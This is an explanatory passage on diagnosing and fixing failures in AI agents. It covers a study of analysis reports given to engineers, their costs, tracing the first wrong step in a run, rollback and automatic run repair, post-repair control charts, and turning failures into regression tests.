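Manglik and colleagues gave professional software engineers reports on failed runs and asked them to improve the software around an agent. Some engineers received a report written by Insights Generator, and others received one written by Claude Code with several helper agents. They didn't know which system had written their report. The table shows the share of new tasks that the agents solved after these changes.

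| | Spreadsheet tasks | Long professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 27.0% | 19.4% |
| With the Claude Code report | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| With the Insights Generator report | 57.4% | 20.5% |

On the spreadsheet tasks, the improvement was 30.4 percentage points with the Insights Generator report and 16.2 with the other report. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but each group had only six engineers, all using the same report. The study therefore compares two particular reports, and another run of either system might produce a better or worse one. No group worked without a report, so the improvements include any gains the engineers would have made on their own.

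Much of the gain could have come without the reports. In a separate test, a coding agent raised the success rate on spreadsheet tasks from a little over 40% to 78% without any traces or report, and to 84% with reports from Insights Generator. On the long professional tasks, the engineers' gain of one percentage point amounts to fewer than two of 144 tasks.

An analysis cost $44 and took 48 minutes on average on the two benchmarks with shorter traces, and cost about $174 on the long professional tasks. A cheaper open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, reduced the cost to between $8 and $19. Running an analysis is affordable after a serious alert, but expensive for every small fluctuation.

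A hypothesis can still be confirmed by chance, because the investigators test many hypotheses on traces that include the scouts' sample. Checking the main findings on new traces would reduce this risk. A pattern that is common in failed runs also may not cause the failures. For instance, difficult tasks may lead to both long runs and failures.

### The first wrong step

To find the cause of an error in a single trace, a reviewer can start with the wrong result and work backwards. In a trace where a customer received EUR 120.00 instead of EUR 108.00, the eligibility check in step 4 has the right amount and the refund call in step 5 has the wrong one, so step 5 is the first wrong step. In a longer run, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it, as Huo and colleagues describe.

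Even if a model judge has identified a step as the source of a failure, the reviewer should read the steps before it to check whether the agent had the information it needed. If it didn't, the fault lies in an earlier step or in a tool. The reviewer can also replay the run from the identified step with a corrected action to test whether that step caused the failure. Agents behave partly at random, so this takes several replays with the correction and several without it.

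### Repair, rollback and new tests

If the decline began with a new version and is causing harm, it is usually best to go back to the old version before looking for the exact cause. Going back doesn't help if the cause is a tool or a change in requests. In that case, the operator can switch off the affected action or send the affected requests to people until a fix is ready.

Software can sometimes repair a single run before the user sees the answer. Dubey tested this on tasks where the agent had to calculate a total from tool results. A program recalculated the total and checked that the agent had made all the required calls. It caught 96% of failed runs without flagging any of 63 sound ones. The software then returned each flagged run to the last step where the agent had gathered information, and the agent continued from there.

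This recovered 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again. The overall success rate rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. The most effective message to the agent gave only the name of the failed check, not the correct values. These were small models working on tasks that a program could check exactly, so other agents may benefit less. An agent that returns to an earlier step could also make the same payment twice.

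After a repair, the operator should watch the score more closely for a while. A simple way to do this, described in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, is to restart the cumulative sum at half its limit instead of at zero. If the problem remains and the score is off by one standard deviation, the alert comes after 6 values on average instead of 10. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, going from one every 465 values to one every 430.

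Finally, the failed case should become a test that runs before each release. Grafana can turn a live conversation into a test case. The test needs the request, the tool results and a condition that the run must meet, such as a refund equal to the authorised amount. One run of the test may not be enough. If a fault appears in 20% of runs, it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.
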